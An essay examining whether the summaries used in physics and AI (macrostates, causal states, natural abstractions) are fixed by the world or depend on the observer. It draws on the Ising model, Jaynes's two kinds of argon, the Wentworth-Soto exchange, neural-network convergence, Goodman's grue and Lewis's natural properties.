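For the Ising model at its critical temperature, the magnetization has Δ = 1/8. The next quantity, the local energy, measures how well neighbouring spins align and has Δ = 1. Across a buffer a tenth as long as the circumference, the magnetization keeps 85 per cent of its squared signal and the energy keeps 28 per cent, so both could be worth recording. Across a buffer as long as the circumference, the magnetization keeps 21 per cent and the energy less than 0.001 per cent.

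Gordon and colleagues prove that, with a thick buffer, the best summary depends on the block only through the most relevant quantity. They also solved the bottleneck equations numerically for a small Ising cylinder, three magnets around, and the value of β at which a summary first appears closely matched their formula. The theorem doesn't depend on this numerical check.

The result strongly supports natural summaries. The bottleneck's answer matches a notion of relevance that physicists developed independently, and any sufficiently thick buffer gives it. You have to choose a distance, but a wide range of distances gives the same feature. The conditions are fairly demanding, though. The system needs a spatial layout, short-range interactions and a field-theory description, which the populations of neurons discussed earlier may not have. Gordon and colleagues say that relevant features have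 meaning only "relative to the task at hand", and the task in their theorem is to predict what is far away.

Kline and Palmer (2021), in *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, examine what happens when the task is something else. They restrict themselves to variables that follow bell curves, for which the bottleneck has an exact solution. In that case, compressing twice is equivalent to compressing once with a different β. If you define

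b = β / (β − 1)

the b's of successive steps multiply, as zoom factors do. Two steps with β = 2 each have b = 2, and together they equal one step with β = 4/3, for which b = 4. This is like halving the resolution of a photograph twice, except that the variables need not be arranged in space.

In ordinary renormalization, physicists choose a cutoff scheme, a rule for which details to drop first, and they usually drop the shortest waves. Kline and Palmer show that choosing this rule corresponds to choosing how Y depends on X. Some choices of Y lead to variables that aren't waves, so they can't be ordered by wavelength. Kline and Palmer suggest that biological function could define "large scale" instead. For a retina, Y might be the position of a moving object a moment later, since other work has found that retinas encode the future of some moving stimuli very efficiently. Long-wave summaries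 therefore answer one query among many, the one most physicists ask.

### The future as the query

Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and others developed from 1989 onwards, uses the whole future as Y. You observe a system at regular intervals and call everything up to now the history. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows:

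P(future | history) = P(future | history′)

Suppose a machine prints a string of 0s and 1s. If it has printed an odd number of 1s since the last 0, it always prints another 1. Otherwise it prints 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are infinitely many possible histories, but the future depends only on whether the current run of 1s has odd length, so the machine has two causal states. The run is odd a third of the time, so remembering the state takes 0.92 bits.

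The causal states are the smallest summary of history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. If a grouping of histories predicts this well, any two histories in the same group must give the same forecast, because merging histories with different forecasts would lose information. Each group therefore lies inside a single causal state, so the grouping is either the same as the causal states or finer. Shalizi and Crutchfield identify the causal states with what the information bottleneck should produce as β grows without limit. They add that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had described essentially the same construction in his account of scientific explanation.

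Causal states resemble natural latents over two variables, the past and the future. They satisfy mediation because, once you know the state, the past adds no information about the future. You can also determine the state from the past. For the machine above, you can determine it from the future too, by counting the 1s before the next 0, so the state is an exact natural latent.

Redundancy fails for some other machines, such as one that never prints two 1s in a row and otherwise prints either digit with equal probability. Its causal state is the last digit printed. If the next digit is a 0, the last one could have been either, so on average 0.67 of the state's 0.92 bits remain uncertain even when the future is known. A causal state always exists, but a natural latent over past and future exists only in special cases. A defender of natural summaries can get existence and uniqueness from this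 theory, but must drop the requirement that each part of the system reveal the summary.

### What Shalizi and Moore leave to the observer

The theory predicts the future of a series of observations, so someone must choose which observations. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore use the need for this choice to answer an old dispute about whether temperature and pressure are features of the world or reflections of human ignorance. They argue that if these quantities were purely features of the world, there should be only one correct level of description. But a fluid has two equally successful descriptions, a thermodynamic one in terms of its total energy and volume and a hydrodynamic one in terms of the density at each point.

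In their account, an investigator begins with the quantities that she can measure and cares about. Each set of readings corresponds to a group of microstates. If the current readings predict future readings as well as the whole past record does, the dynamics are *Markovian*, and the readings define good macrostates. If not, she refines them. For example, a piece of iron's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to before. If she records the iron's current magnetization as well as the field, she no longer needs that history. She chooses the starting variables, but the system's microscopic dynamics determine which refinement she ends up with.

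The variable she adds need not be unique. Shalizi and Moore note that if you already know the pressure and volume of an ideal gas, adding either the temperature or the number of molecules gives the same macrostates. So the dynamics determine how microstates are grouped but not which quantities label the groups, much as natural latents are determined only up to translation.

The refinement can also remove distinctions. The rod-shaped molecules of some liquid crystals behave the same when you turn them end over end. A physicist who didn't know this might record their average direction as an arrow. She would then find that the choice between an arrow and its opposite was random, and that her predictions were just as good when she ignored it.

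This division seems right, and it is clearer than most about where the observer enters. But the observer's part is larger than it may suggest. Someone who could measure the complete microstate would find that it already predicts itself perfectly, so the construction would return the microstate, which takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits to describe for a cubic centimetre of argon. The construction yields temperature and pressure only if the investigator starts with coarse measurements.

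Shalizi and Moore offer a reason to prefer the coarse level. They compare what share of the information in each description helps predict that description's future. In the argon, held at fixed temperature and pressure, only the total energy fluctuates. Specifying it takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87 per cent) help predict the energy a millisecond later. For the microstate, the share is about half over a nanosecond. They call the coarse variables *emergent* when their share is higher than that of the fine ones.

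This is a fact about argon and doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but it doesn't single out one summary. The share is 100 per cent for anything that varies between boxes and never changes within one, such as whether a sealed box contains more than 10^23 atoms. That single bit scores higher than the energy on this measure, though it would describe the gas poorly. Shalizi and Moore conclude that the microscopic physics determines the answer to every question but doesn't make any question preferable to the others. On their account, thermodynamics and hydrodynamics coexist because they answer different questions.

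### Two kinds of argon

The physicist E. T. Jaynes used a puzzle known as the Gibbs paradox to argue for a larger role for the observer. In one case, a box with a partition in the middle holds argon at the same temperature and pressure on both sides. Removing the partition leaves the entropy unchanged, because putting it back restores the original macrostate. If the two sides held different gases, removing the partition would raise the entropy by one bit per atom.

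That difference matters in practice because a membrane that lets only one of two gases through can act as a piston while they mix. With 10^23 atoms at room temperature, an ideal engine using this membrane could do about 280 joules of work, enough to lift a ten-kilogram weight nearly three metres. With the same gas on both sides, it could do none.

Jaynes imagined that argon comes in two kinds that nobody has yet told apart, and that somebody later discovers a substance that dissolves only one of them. Before the discovery, physicists who say that mixing equal amounts of the two kinds leaves entropy unchanged never make a wrong prediction, because none of their equipment responds to the difference. Afterwards, they say that mixing raises entropy by one bit per atom, and they can build an engine that extracts work from the mixing. Jaynes concluded that entropy depends on both the physical system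 and the macrovariables that an experimenter can control.

If zero was a mistake and the true entropy was higher all along, nobody could state any entropy with confidence until every hidden difference had been found. Quantum mechanics partly answers this worry, because two atoms in the same quantum state are exactly alike, so the list of possible differences comes to an end. In practice, though, chemists' tables usually leave out the entropy of isotope mixing and nuclear orientation, because these contributions cancel in ordinary reactions. The tables are correct for chemistry but would be wrong for an engine that separated isotopes.

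Shalizi and Moore object to Jaynes's broader view that entropy measures somebody's ignorance. They say this view absurdly implies that an ice cube melts when an observer becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. Their objection counts against treating ignorance as a cause, but it doesn't undermine the argon example. The two kinds of argon mix regardless of what anybody knows, and Jaynes's argument there requires only that the entropy assigned to the mixing depend on the list of macrovariables.

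A better reply makes the entropy depend on whether something in contact with the gas responds to the difference between the two kinds of argon, rather than on what the experimenter knows. If the walls of the box contained the selective substance, one kind would seep into them whether or not anyone knew that there were two. The entropy is then relative to the box's surroundings, but not to the person describing it. This fits Shalizi and Moore's scheme well. Pressure, volume and temperature predict their own future when the substance is absent, but when it is present, two boxes with identical readings can behave differently, so the macrostates have to include how much of each kind is on each side.

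This reply doesn't remove the observer completely. The engine has a membrane because an engineer wanted the 280 joules, and another engineer with the same box might not have installed one.

### Two neutral-looking questions with different answers

Predicting a system's surroundings and predicting its future both seem like natural goals for a summary, and in a gas they give much the same answer. They give different answers for a memory stick that is lying in a drawer and holds files that exist nowhere else. From the drawer and the room, you can learn the stick's temperature and roughly where it lies, but practically nothing about the files, so the summary omits them if Y is the surroundings. If Y is the stick's own future, and you can read the stick, the summary should include every bit of the files, because each one will still be there tomorrow. The physics of the stick determines the answer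 once you choose Y, but it gives you no reason to prefer either choice.

Each query also needs further choices before it has an answer. Predicting "the surroundings", for example, requires choosing a block, a boundary and a buffer. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method, like natural latents, still works when variables are re-described within a region, but not when the re-description mixes regions. It therefore depends on the same division into places as Wentworth's reply, which appeals to locality.

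Asking a summary to predict the system's future avoids some of these choices. The division between past and future doesn't mix regions of space, and every observer has to make it. But it still requires a list of observables and a time step. Shalizi and Moore consider a litre of argon at a fixed temperature. If its energy is measured once a year, each reading is useless for predicting the next, so all histories give the same forecast and there is only one causal state, which contains no information. If the energy is measured every millisecond, it is mostly predictable.

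How much these choices matter depends on the system. In a sealed and perfectly insulated box, the energy never changes, so every time step longer than the gas takes to settle gives the same summary. In the critical magnets, every thick buffer gives the same summary. In these cases a defender can fairly say that the world determines the summary, since people who chose different time steps or buffers would still agree. That claim is much harder to defend for glass, which Shalizi and Moore describe as brittle under quick stresses and effectively liquid under slow ones. They also report that spin glasses, magnetic materials with a similar disorder, can respond differently to oscillating fields over sixteen orders of magnitude in frequency. Shalizi and Moore can still eliminate memory effects by tracking how likely the material is to be in each of its many nearly stable arrangements, but which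 arrangements count as nearly stable depends on how long you intend to watch.

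## Sensors, goals and whether capable agents converge

Shalizi and Moore conclude that physics gives no reason to favour one question over another. Even if they are right, some summaries might still count as natural. Agents with different goals could end up with the same summaries because they can predict only so much about the world. Wentworth argued along these lines in February 2024, when Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, asked him whether natural abstractions depend on an agent's goals.

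### An agent that cares about one atom

Soto suggested that people find the pressure of a gas useful because they care about large-scale patterns, being large-scale patterns themselves. An agent that cared only about the exact position of one particle would have no use for pressure. Wentworth disagreed, saying that pressure, temperature and volume contain nearly all the information a gas's state gives about its state at a later time, provided the two times aren't too close together. The particle's position is part of that later state, so the same three numbers summarize whatever you could know about it. He allowed an exception for an agent that cares only about some fine digit of the position. It can't predict that digit better than chance, so it needs no summary at all.

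Soto objected that pressure and the particle's position group the microstates in unrelated ways. By symmetry, pressure gives no information about where any particular particle is, so tracking pressure doesn't help an agent follow the particle.

They were partly talking about different things. A summary is *sufficient* if adding more information wouldn't improve your forecast. If nothing you can measure would improve the forecast, any summary is sufficient, even an irrelevant one. Pressure can therefore be sufficient for predicting the particle's position without helping to predict it.

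Wentworth then argued that "you don't get to pick which macrostates to track" because your observations determine which states you can tell apart, and you can only choose how much more information to discard. No instrument is infinitely precise and collisions amplify small errors, so a reading taken now won't help you find the particle much later.

How far ahead the agent predicts matters, though. A marked atom in the box of helium loses its original direction within about a nanosecond, but it doesn't get far because it keeps changing direction. After a millisecond it typically ends up about a millimetre from where it started, and the box is 16 centimetres across. If the gas is still, the atom takes about a minute to become equally likely to be anywhere. Until then, an agent that knows roughly where the atom was can predict roughly where it is, which it couldn't do from pressure, temperature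 and volume alone. (The atom has to differ from the others, because identical helium atoms have no separate identities in quantum mechanics.) So Soto's agent does need an extra macrovariable, the atom's rough position, for up to about a minute. After that Wentworth is right, and the best forecast is that the atom could be anywhere in the box.

Soto then restated the position. An agent's senses let it draw only a limited set S of distinctions, and a natural abstraction is a short summary of nearly all the information in S. An agent with different senses has a different S, and possibly a different summary, so natural abstractions depend on the observer. He added that they may also depend on goals, if the summary has to serve one chosen variable instead of the whole of S. Wentworth replied that this all sounded right.

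### Whatever mind observes the gas

Wentworth seemed to take the opposite view in *The Plan* (2025), an annual account of his research. He distinguishes two ways of studying natural abstractions. The *mind-first* approach trains neural networks on data from the physical world and looks for what they represent in common. The *territory-first* approach looks for properties of physical systems that make particular summaries suit them. His example is a gas, in which collisions multiply any observer's initial uncertainty, so that the gas's energy, particle number and volume soon summarize everything that helps to predict its motion. He says this holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

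The two statements are consistent if "helps to predict" means "helps an observer with limited precision to predict". In 2024 Wentworth accepted that a summary is relative to what an observer can distinguish. In 2025 he claimed that, for a gas, all observers get the same summary. Both can be true, because observers who can distinguish different things may still get the same summary.

The physics strongly supports him on the detailed motion of the atoms. Even if each collision only doubles an error, as with the billiard balls, an instrument a thousand times more precise lets you predict only about ten more collisions, or less than two nanoseconds. Predicting a microsecond ahead would take about 7,000 extra binary digits in each measurement. Quantum mechanics rules that out, because position and velocity can't both be exact. Even with the best compromise between the two, an atom's position is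 uncertain by about 1.5 nanometres by its next collision. That is several times the atom's own width, so no mind with any instrument could forecast how the atoms will bounce.

Sensors matter much more in systems where errors don't grow. In the row of masses on ideal springs, a small error in the starting positions stays small, so instruments a thousand times more precise give forecasts that stay a thousand times more precise indefinitely. Even for a gas, better sensors can lengthen the list of useful quantities. The nuclei of helium-3 act like tiny magnets, and in a suitable glass cell they can stay aligned for days. Only an observer with a magnetic sensor has a reason to add this alignment to energy, particle number and volume. Wentworth's statement still holds here because he restricts it to the gas's motion, which the alignment hardly affects, but that restriction is a choice of query.

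Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, objects to the gas example for a different reason. Counting microstates in classical mechanics requires dividing a continuous range of positions and momenta into cells. Nothing in classical physics determines the size of the cells, and the entropy depends on it. She takes this to show that the macrovariables also depend on a choice. But cell size doesn't affect temperature or pressure, which depend only on how the entropy changes with energy and volume. Doubling the width of every cell in all six dimensions removes six bits per atom from the entropy, whether the gas is at 290 or 310 kelvin. Her objection is stronger when applied to the choice of which quantities define a macrostate, as Jaynes's two kinds of argon show.

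### Agents that learn their goals late

Soto's question also matters in practice, because Wentworth hopes to align an AI system by finding its internal concepts, choosing one that is a good target, and redirecting the system's search towards it. Soto worried that a system that came to care about some pattern of molecules might reshape its concepts around that pattern, and that people might then be unable to understand them.

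Wentworth answered that some goals push an agent towards general intelligence. In a game whose players find out how to win only near the end, it makes sense to gather resources and information and to build general-purpose tools, since these will probably help whatever the winning condition is. Such a player needs to learn many abstractions in advance and pick up new ones on the way. Wentworth thinks humans are like this. They don't track every natural abstraction around them, but they could learn almost any of them if they needed to. He expects any AI system capable enough to be dangerous or very useful to have the same ability. People could then learn a concept about molecules even if it were new to them.

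Suppose the state of a game is 100 independent coin flips, and winning will depend on one of them. A player who knows which one from the start needs to remember only that flip. Players who find out at the end have to remember all 100, so they all keep the same record, whatever their winning conditions turn out to be. If each can remember only ten flips, they will keep the ten that seem most likely to matter, and players with different expectations will keep different ones. Learning their goals late therefore leads agents to keep the same information only if they have enough memory or similar expectations.

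Soto extended the argument to sensors. People can't see infrared light, but they have built thermal cameras, and the laws of physics connect what they can see to what they can't. Over time their set S grows into a larger set S′, and they handle the new distinctions almost as easily as the old ones. Agents keep finding reasons to extend their sets, since even a person's survival could depend on the position of one electron. Agents that start with different senses and goals should therefore end up with much the same S′. Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments.

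This argument is about what agents could track, which may differ a lot from what they do track. William Herschel discovered infrared in 1800 by placing a thermometer just beyond the red end of a spectrum. People already had the ability to do this and needed only a reason to try it. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes a similar point about honeybees, whose dances show other bees where to find nectar. People can learn what the dances mean, but it took researchers years of deliberate study. The paper argues that if minds share an abstraction only when one of them deliberately studies the other, it is misleading to say that they converge on it naturally. This is a fair criticism of the word "natural", but it weakens Wentworth's practical aim less, since that aim only requires that people be able to understand an AI system's concepts once they look for them.

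### Cheap summaries and a discrete list

In reply to the critic, Wentworth made the hypothesis more precise. He said that any environment contains a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. In his version, a fully general and capable agent can use nearly all of them, a weaker agent uses some, and weaker agents with similar senses or goals tend to share more of them. He doesn't expect to find agents using a continuum of abstractions.

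An agent can reason without natural abstractions, he explained, but not both correctly and efficiently. It can reason about the atoms directly, which is correct but inefficient, or use an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, which makes its predictions wrong. Avoiding natural abstractions might require exponentially more computation, for instance to simulate everything at the quantum level, or exponentially more data.

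Whether agents with different hardware settle on the same summary depends partly on how much the computing resources needed for the alternatives differ. A complete quantum description of 300 qubits takes about 10^90 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no improvement in hardware will make it practical. But if a rival needs only two or three times the computing resources of the natural summary, an agent with different hardware might find that the rival needs less, so which summary is more efficient depends partly on the agent.

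A reader of the exchange treated naturalness as a matter of degree, with some abstractions requiring fewer resources than others, and suggested that a strong version of the hypothesis would predict sharp jumps in the resources required. Such jumps probably exist in some systems but not others, like the plateaus in the coin-flip message.

Another reader contrasted distance with the units used to measure it. Different cultures have used metres, yards, cubits and stadia, but all measured distance. Honeybees of one subspecies switch to a different dance when food is more than about 40 metres away. Distance is a good candidate for Wentworth's discrete list, but the 40-metre threshold is one cut on a continuum, and another species could easily put it elsewhere.

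### Two cameras

The critic's main example compares two systems with the same goals and the same freedom to explore, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one. If only the colour system forms an abstraction for "blue", the critic expects defenders of the hypothesis to blame the camera, and to find a similar excuse for any other difference between systems. The hypothesis would then apply only to systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. With enough such conditions, it reduces to the claim that identical systems form identical abstractions, which the critic calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis".

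Of these four conditions, Wentworth accepts only the shared environment. He thinks agents with very different senses need more capability before they converge. Different goals and constraints shouldn't prevent convergence, as long as they reward general-purpose abilities and the agents acquire those abilities.

The example gives some support to both sides. Nobody can recover the colours from a black-and-white picture alone. Under a common conversion formula, the brightest blue on a screen and a dark red become the same shade of grey, and no amount of intelligence can distinguish two things that produce identical readings. But a system that can act could hold coloured glass in front of its camera. In 1861 James Clerk Maxwell showed a colour image made from three black-and-white photographs taken through red, green and blue filters. The black-and-white system could do the same if it had the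 filters and a reason to try them.

However, it wouldn't necessarily find "blue". Light can be any mixture of wavelengths, and human eyes reduce the mixture to three numbers. Red and green light together can look the same as pure yellow light, though a spectrometer can tell them apart. Systems with good enough instruments would probably converge on the spectrum, and might learn "blue" only as a fact about human eyes.

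A reader of *The Plan* raised the same problem for concepts such as love and humour, which may depend on how human minds work and so be less natural for an AI system. A system that has to predict people has a reason to learn these concepts, and Wentworth told Soto he expects a general AI system to track most general properties of humans. But it could learn what people mean by love, or by blue, without using the concept in its own thinking as people do.

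### Learning language by touch

The critic also suggested that a deaf and blind person with only a sense of smell would form different abstractions from a sighted person who couldn't smell. A reader answered that deaf-blind people can in practice use all the abstractions that others use, though perhaps with a different inner representation. In the Tadoma method, a deaf-blind person follows speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and neck. Helen Keller learned to speak without being able to hear. The reader compared this to how people have learned physics despite their limited natural senses.

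This is good evidence that different senses can lead to the same concepts. It doesn't cover a person who has only smell, since deaf-blind learners rely mostly on touch. These learners also have human brains, and their teachers already have the concepts, so either could explain the agreement. A proper test of Wentworth's claim would need a learner with different senses, a different kind of mind and no human teacher.

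### Networks that learn from human data

Neural networks meet part of that requirement, because they don't have human brains, and networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different training goals and data are converging on one statistical model of reality.

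Stakenborg accepts that the networks are converging, but thinks shared human data explains it. Photographs show what people thought worth photographing, and cameras record the wavelengths people can see. Text is organized around human concepts. A network trained on photographs and one trained on text will both learn a concept of a car, because people photographed the cars and wrote the text. In her account, networks settle into a region of similar solutions that depends on the physical scale of the data, the people who collected it and the tendencies that learning algorithms share. Networks trained only on quantum simulations or cosmological data might settle somewhere else.

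She also finds the evidence for shared features narrow, since much of it comes from image networks trained on ordinary photographs. The clearest cases are detectors for edges and curves, which are close to the mathematically best way to encode small patches of an image. She says it is no more surprising that networks agree on these than that calculators agree on the value of pi. There is much less evidence that networks share features such as "dog" or "tree".

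Stakenborg argues that even a network that learned from every kind of data would not escape the human viewpoint, because human instruments, which reflect human theories, would have collected all of it. This seems less convincing than the rest of her case. Radio telescopes and X-ray crystallography record things that no human sense can detect, and their results have often surprised the people who built them. That people built the instruments doesn't show that other instruments would lead to other concepts, though nobody has shown that they would lead to the same ones. Shared data and natural abstractions both predict that today's networks will agree, so their agreement is weak evidence for either explanation.

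In a comment on the essay, a reader reported experiments that give mixed evidence on whether capable agents converge on the same concepts. The reader trained networks to learn which items tend to occur close together in a sequence. One network memorized its training data with 97 per cent accuracy but could apply nothing it had learned to new material. When a network of the same design had too much data to memorize, accuracy fell to about 43 per cent, but the concepts it formed also applied to novels it hadn't seen. This suggests that convergence isn't automatic, since it can depend on how far training forces a network to compress. On the other hand, shuffling the order of the items removed 95 per cent of the signal, so the network had learned something about sequences. The approach also worked on both text and gene-expression data, raising one test score from 0.534 to 0.902, where 0.5 is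 guessing. These are one person's figures, and they suggest that both kinds of data contain structure the method can find, but not that two different minds would form the same concepts from the same world.

### What would count against convergence

Wentworth says one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that agents with different goals, constraints or training pressures do not converge, even though they share most of their environment and have acquired general-purpose abilities. Finding agents that use a continuum of abstractions would also count against it.

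Because the hypothesis requires general ability, a defender could dismiss any agent that fails to converge as not capable enough. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure ability separately, for example by testing the agents on unfamiliar tasks before examining their concepts. If two agents did well on the same wide range of tasks, but neither's main concepts were a function of the other's, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Current tools aren't ready for this test, because two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can list different features. A difference between two agents' lists might therefore come from the tool.

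The critic suggests that even after such a failure, defenders could make the weaker claim that there is an objective set of abstractions, though many minds never use it. General relativity, for example, could be the correct account of gravity even for an agent that never needs it. To establish convergence, defenders would also have to prove something further, such as that any agent that reliably achieves its goals must use abstractions from the objective set. The critic thinks this sounds promising and asks whether anyone has worked on it.

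### Averaging over observers

Soto proposed calling a summary natural if it is good on average across all observers and goals, or across some large class of them. This would remove the dependence on any one observer. He noted that deciding what "on average" means would probably be tricky, and he thought the definition wouldn't be much use if observers' abstractions differed widely.

In the information bottleneck example with two coin flips, the best one-bit summary depended on whether the question was about the first coin, the second coin or whether they match, and it gave no information about the other two questions. Which summary is most natural therefore depends on how the questions are weighted. With equal weights, each summary provides a third of a bit on average, and none is more natural than the others. If the first question gets 80 per cent of the weight and the others 10 per cent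 each, recording the first coin provides 0.8 bits on average and the other two summaries provide 0.1 each.

The same problem arises for larger systems. If all microstates are equally likely and you give equal weight to every possible yes-or-no question about them, any two summaries with the same group sizes get the same average score, because swapping microstates doesn't change the list of questions. Pressure would do no better than a random grouping with the same group sizes. Soto used a similar argument against a reader who suspected that natural summaries are the parts of the world with unusually wide influence. He replied that if you count every possible partition, you can always construct as many that depend on one summary as on another.

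The weights therefore have to favour some observers or questions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* proposes that a concept is more natural the more strongly it is favoured by algorithms that learn our universe efficiently, weighting each algorithm by its efficiency. This is better than equal weights, because the universe affects which algorithms are efficient. But efficiency involves data, time and memory, and somebody has to decide how much memory is worth an hour of computation. Another option is to weight each concept by how many existing observers use it. There are roughly 10^30 bacteria on Earth and fewer than 10^10 people, so the chemical gradients that bacteria follow would count as far more natural than pressure.

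## Natural properties as a foundation for objective concepts

Averaging over observers ranks summaries only after someone chooses the weights. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a ranking that doesn't depend on observers. He held that some properties mark real similarities between things, whether or not anyone ever looks, and that most properties don't. If he was right, some variables are better than others for everyone. His case rests largely on two puzzles, one about prediction and one about meaning, that seem unsolvable if all properties have equal status.

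### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman posed the puzzle about prediction in the 1940s. For some chosen future date, a thing is grue if somebody observes it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two statements disagree about the emeralds that nobody observes before the date. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses that Goodman was asking why we treat only one of these statements as a legitimate conjecture, not why the future should resemble the past.

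Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition doesn't set it apart from green, because which definition mentions a date depends on the words we start with. He defined bleen as blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would need the date to define green, as grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise. Each pair of words converts into the other by the same recipe, much as the two positions in the tube convert into their sum and difference and back.

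A similar trick works on whole theories. The heater described earlier obeyed two equations, one for the dial A and one for the room B. Define a new quantity

Ξ = (A[t] − A[t−1])² + (B[t] − A[t−1] − e)²

Ξ is zero exactly when both equations hold, so the theory consists of one law, Ξ = 0. Scorzato points out that any theory can be rewritten this way. The advice to choose the simplest theory that fits the data is therefore empty until someone fixes the vocabulary in which theories are stated.

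Scorzato's own solution appeals to measurement. An instrument gives a reading with an error bar, which is an unbroken range around a central value, and rewriting a theory doesn't generally preserve such ranges. In chaotic billiards, one of his examples, you could describe a ball by where it will be after thirty collisions, which is a well-defined function of its present state. But because collisions amplify errors, a narrow range of that variable corresponds to a vast number of separate, tiny ranges of the ball's present direction, and no protractor gives such a reading. He measures a theory's complexity by its shortest formulation among those whose basic quantities somebody could measure directly. This rules out the trick with Ξ, and in the billiards case the reason is physical. He allows that in other cases the limits are practical, so the permitted basic quantities can vary with the equipment.

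### Reinterpreting every word

Hilary Putnam's puzzle is about what determines the things our words refer to. Suppose the only requirement is that our whole theory of the world be true. We can pair off the things in the world so that London's partner is Sydney, then let "London" refer to Sydney and "is in England" apply to the partner of anything in England. "London is in England" is still true. If we reinterpret every name and predicate this way, every sentence keeps its truth value, so the truth of our sentences doesn't determine what our words refer to.

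The *model-theoretic argument* goes further. Almost any consistent theory is true of almost any world under some interpretation, if the world contains enough things. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory, one that passes every possible test, might still be false.

One might try to fix what words refer to by adding a rule, for example that a word refers to whatever normally causes people to use it. Putnam answered that the rule is just more theory, and that its words can be reinterpreted too. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that the interpretation must obey the rule itself, not merely make our statement of the rule true. He seems right about that, but he accepts that the rule can't be one that we lay down, because we would have to do so in words that need interpreting. Since we do manage to refer to things, he argues, some constraint must hold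 whatever we say or think, and he looks for it in the things referred to. This argument by elimination supports the existence of a constraint better than it supports any particular one.

### Lewis's ranking

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, treats a property as a class of things. Any class will do, however miscellaneous, so any two things share infinitely many properties, however alike or different they are. A small minority of properties are *perfectly natural*. Things that share one really resemble each other, these properties account for what things can cause, and together they are roughly the minimum needed to describe the world completely. Lewis leaves it to physics to find them, and gives mass, charge and the "colours" and "flavours" of quarks as examples. He remarks that when physicists discovered that neutrinos are not all alike, they must have discovered more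 than that neutrinos belong to different classes, which everyone already knew.

Other properties are natural to some degree. The shorter the chain of definitions that connects a property to the perfectly natural ones, the more natural it is. Silver is more natural than metal, metal is more natural than green, and green is more natural than grue. This breaks Goodman's symmetry. Green and blue can be defined from grue and bleen as easily as the reverse, but only green and blue are close to the physics of light.

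Lewis also uses naturalness to constrain meaning, an idea philosophers call *reference magnetism*. On his view, the right interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making the speakers' theory true and assigning natural properties to their words. The interpretation with Sydney does badly on naturalness, because specifying "is the partner of something in England" requires specifying "is in England" and then adding the pairing.

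Lewis applies the same idea to thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives a version of a well-known example from Saul Kripke. The "quus" of two numbers is their sum if the sum is below 57, and 5 otherwise. Thirty quus twenty is 50, but thirty quus forty is 5. If a child has only handled small sums, nothing she has done shows whether she means plus or quus. Lewis says she means plus, because defining quus takes an extra "or", which makes it less natural. She could mean quus, but only by going out of her way. He also holds that a property's naturalness doesn't depend on our interest in it, and that naturalness helps determine what our thoughts are about.

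A cut is not a property of any single thing, so Lewis's ranking doesn't obviously apply to it. In 2011 the philosopher Theodore Sider extended the idea from properties to structure in general, including the structure expressed by logical words such as "there is". He imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. Its inhabitants ignore that boundary and sort everything by a second plane, drawn at an angle to the first. All their statements are true, but they seem to have missed something. Someone who shares that reaction can also say that splitting two particles into a sum and a difference gives an accurate description that divides the system in the wrong place.

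### Temperature and its shorter rivals

Temperature needs a long definition, which can't be shortened to "whatever thermometers respond to". Lewis says that a lump of butter melts in a hot skillet because of the rapid motion of molecules, not because of the presence of whatever plays the role of heat. The presence of whatever plays that role is too unnatural a property to cause anything, because quite different things could have played it.

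So the definition has to start from particles. In helium, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms, leaving out any motion of the gas as a whole. But "atom" isn't on the list of perfectly natural properties. A helium atom is two electrons bound to a nucleus of two protons and two neutrons, each proton or neutron is three bound quarks, and "bound" also needs a definition. A definition of temperature that also covers iron and water is harder to give. Statistical mechanics has a short general one, the energy needed to raise the entropy by one unit, but the entropy depends on a list of macrovariables, as Jaynes's example of two kinds of argon shows.

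The average kinetic energy of the electrons has a much shorter definition than temperature, because electrons are already on the list and the definition doesn't need to mention atoms. But each electron in helium has about 40 electronvolts from its motion around the nucleus, which is far more than its share of the atom's thermal motion. Warming the gas from 290 to 310 kelvin therefore raises its temperature by 7 per cent but the average energy of its electrons by only about one part in a hundred million. The number of particles that are either electrons moving left or up quarks moving right also has a short definition, although it is as gerrymandered as grue and useless for predicting the pressure. If a shorter definition makes a quantity more natural, both of these are more natural than temperature.

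Lewis can still explain why the word "temperature" doesn't refer to either of them, because his constraint balances naturalness against use, and nobody uses the word that way. This explains what the word means, but how speakers use it doesn't show that temperature is a better variable regardless of the observer.

Lewis suggests another source of naturalness at large scales. His cat Bruce is a better candidate for reference than the cat-shaped region of miscellaneous matter that follows a few steps behind Bruce, because density and chemical composition change abruptly where Bruce ends. Lewis adds that a property is more natural if it belongs only to things with clear boundaries. This criterion has little to do with the length of a property's definition, and he doesn't say how to weigh the two.

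### Words that refer to numbers

Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that relying on the length of definitions can give absurd results. For example, a theory might claim only that there is a dog and that there is something that isn't a dog. A method devised by the logician Leon Henkin produces an interpretation that makes this theory true. It invents a name for each thing, say Fido and Betsy, interprets the names as the numbers 0 and 1, and applies "dog" only to 0. Williams does the same for all the statements that people find too obvious to question, assuming that these don't require infinitely many things to exist. Every word is then about numbers. You can specify what each predicate applies to by listing the numbers, so the whole interpretation has a finite length m, which is enormous but doesn't depend on physics.

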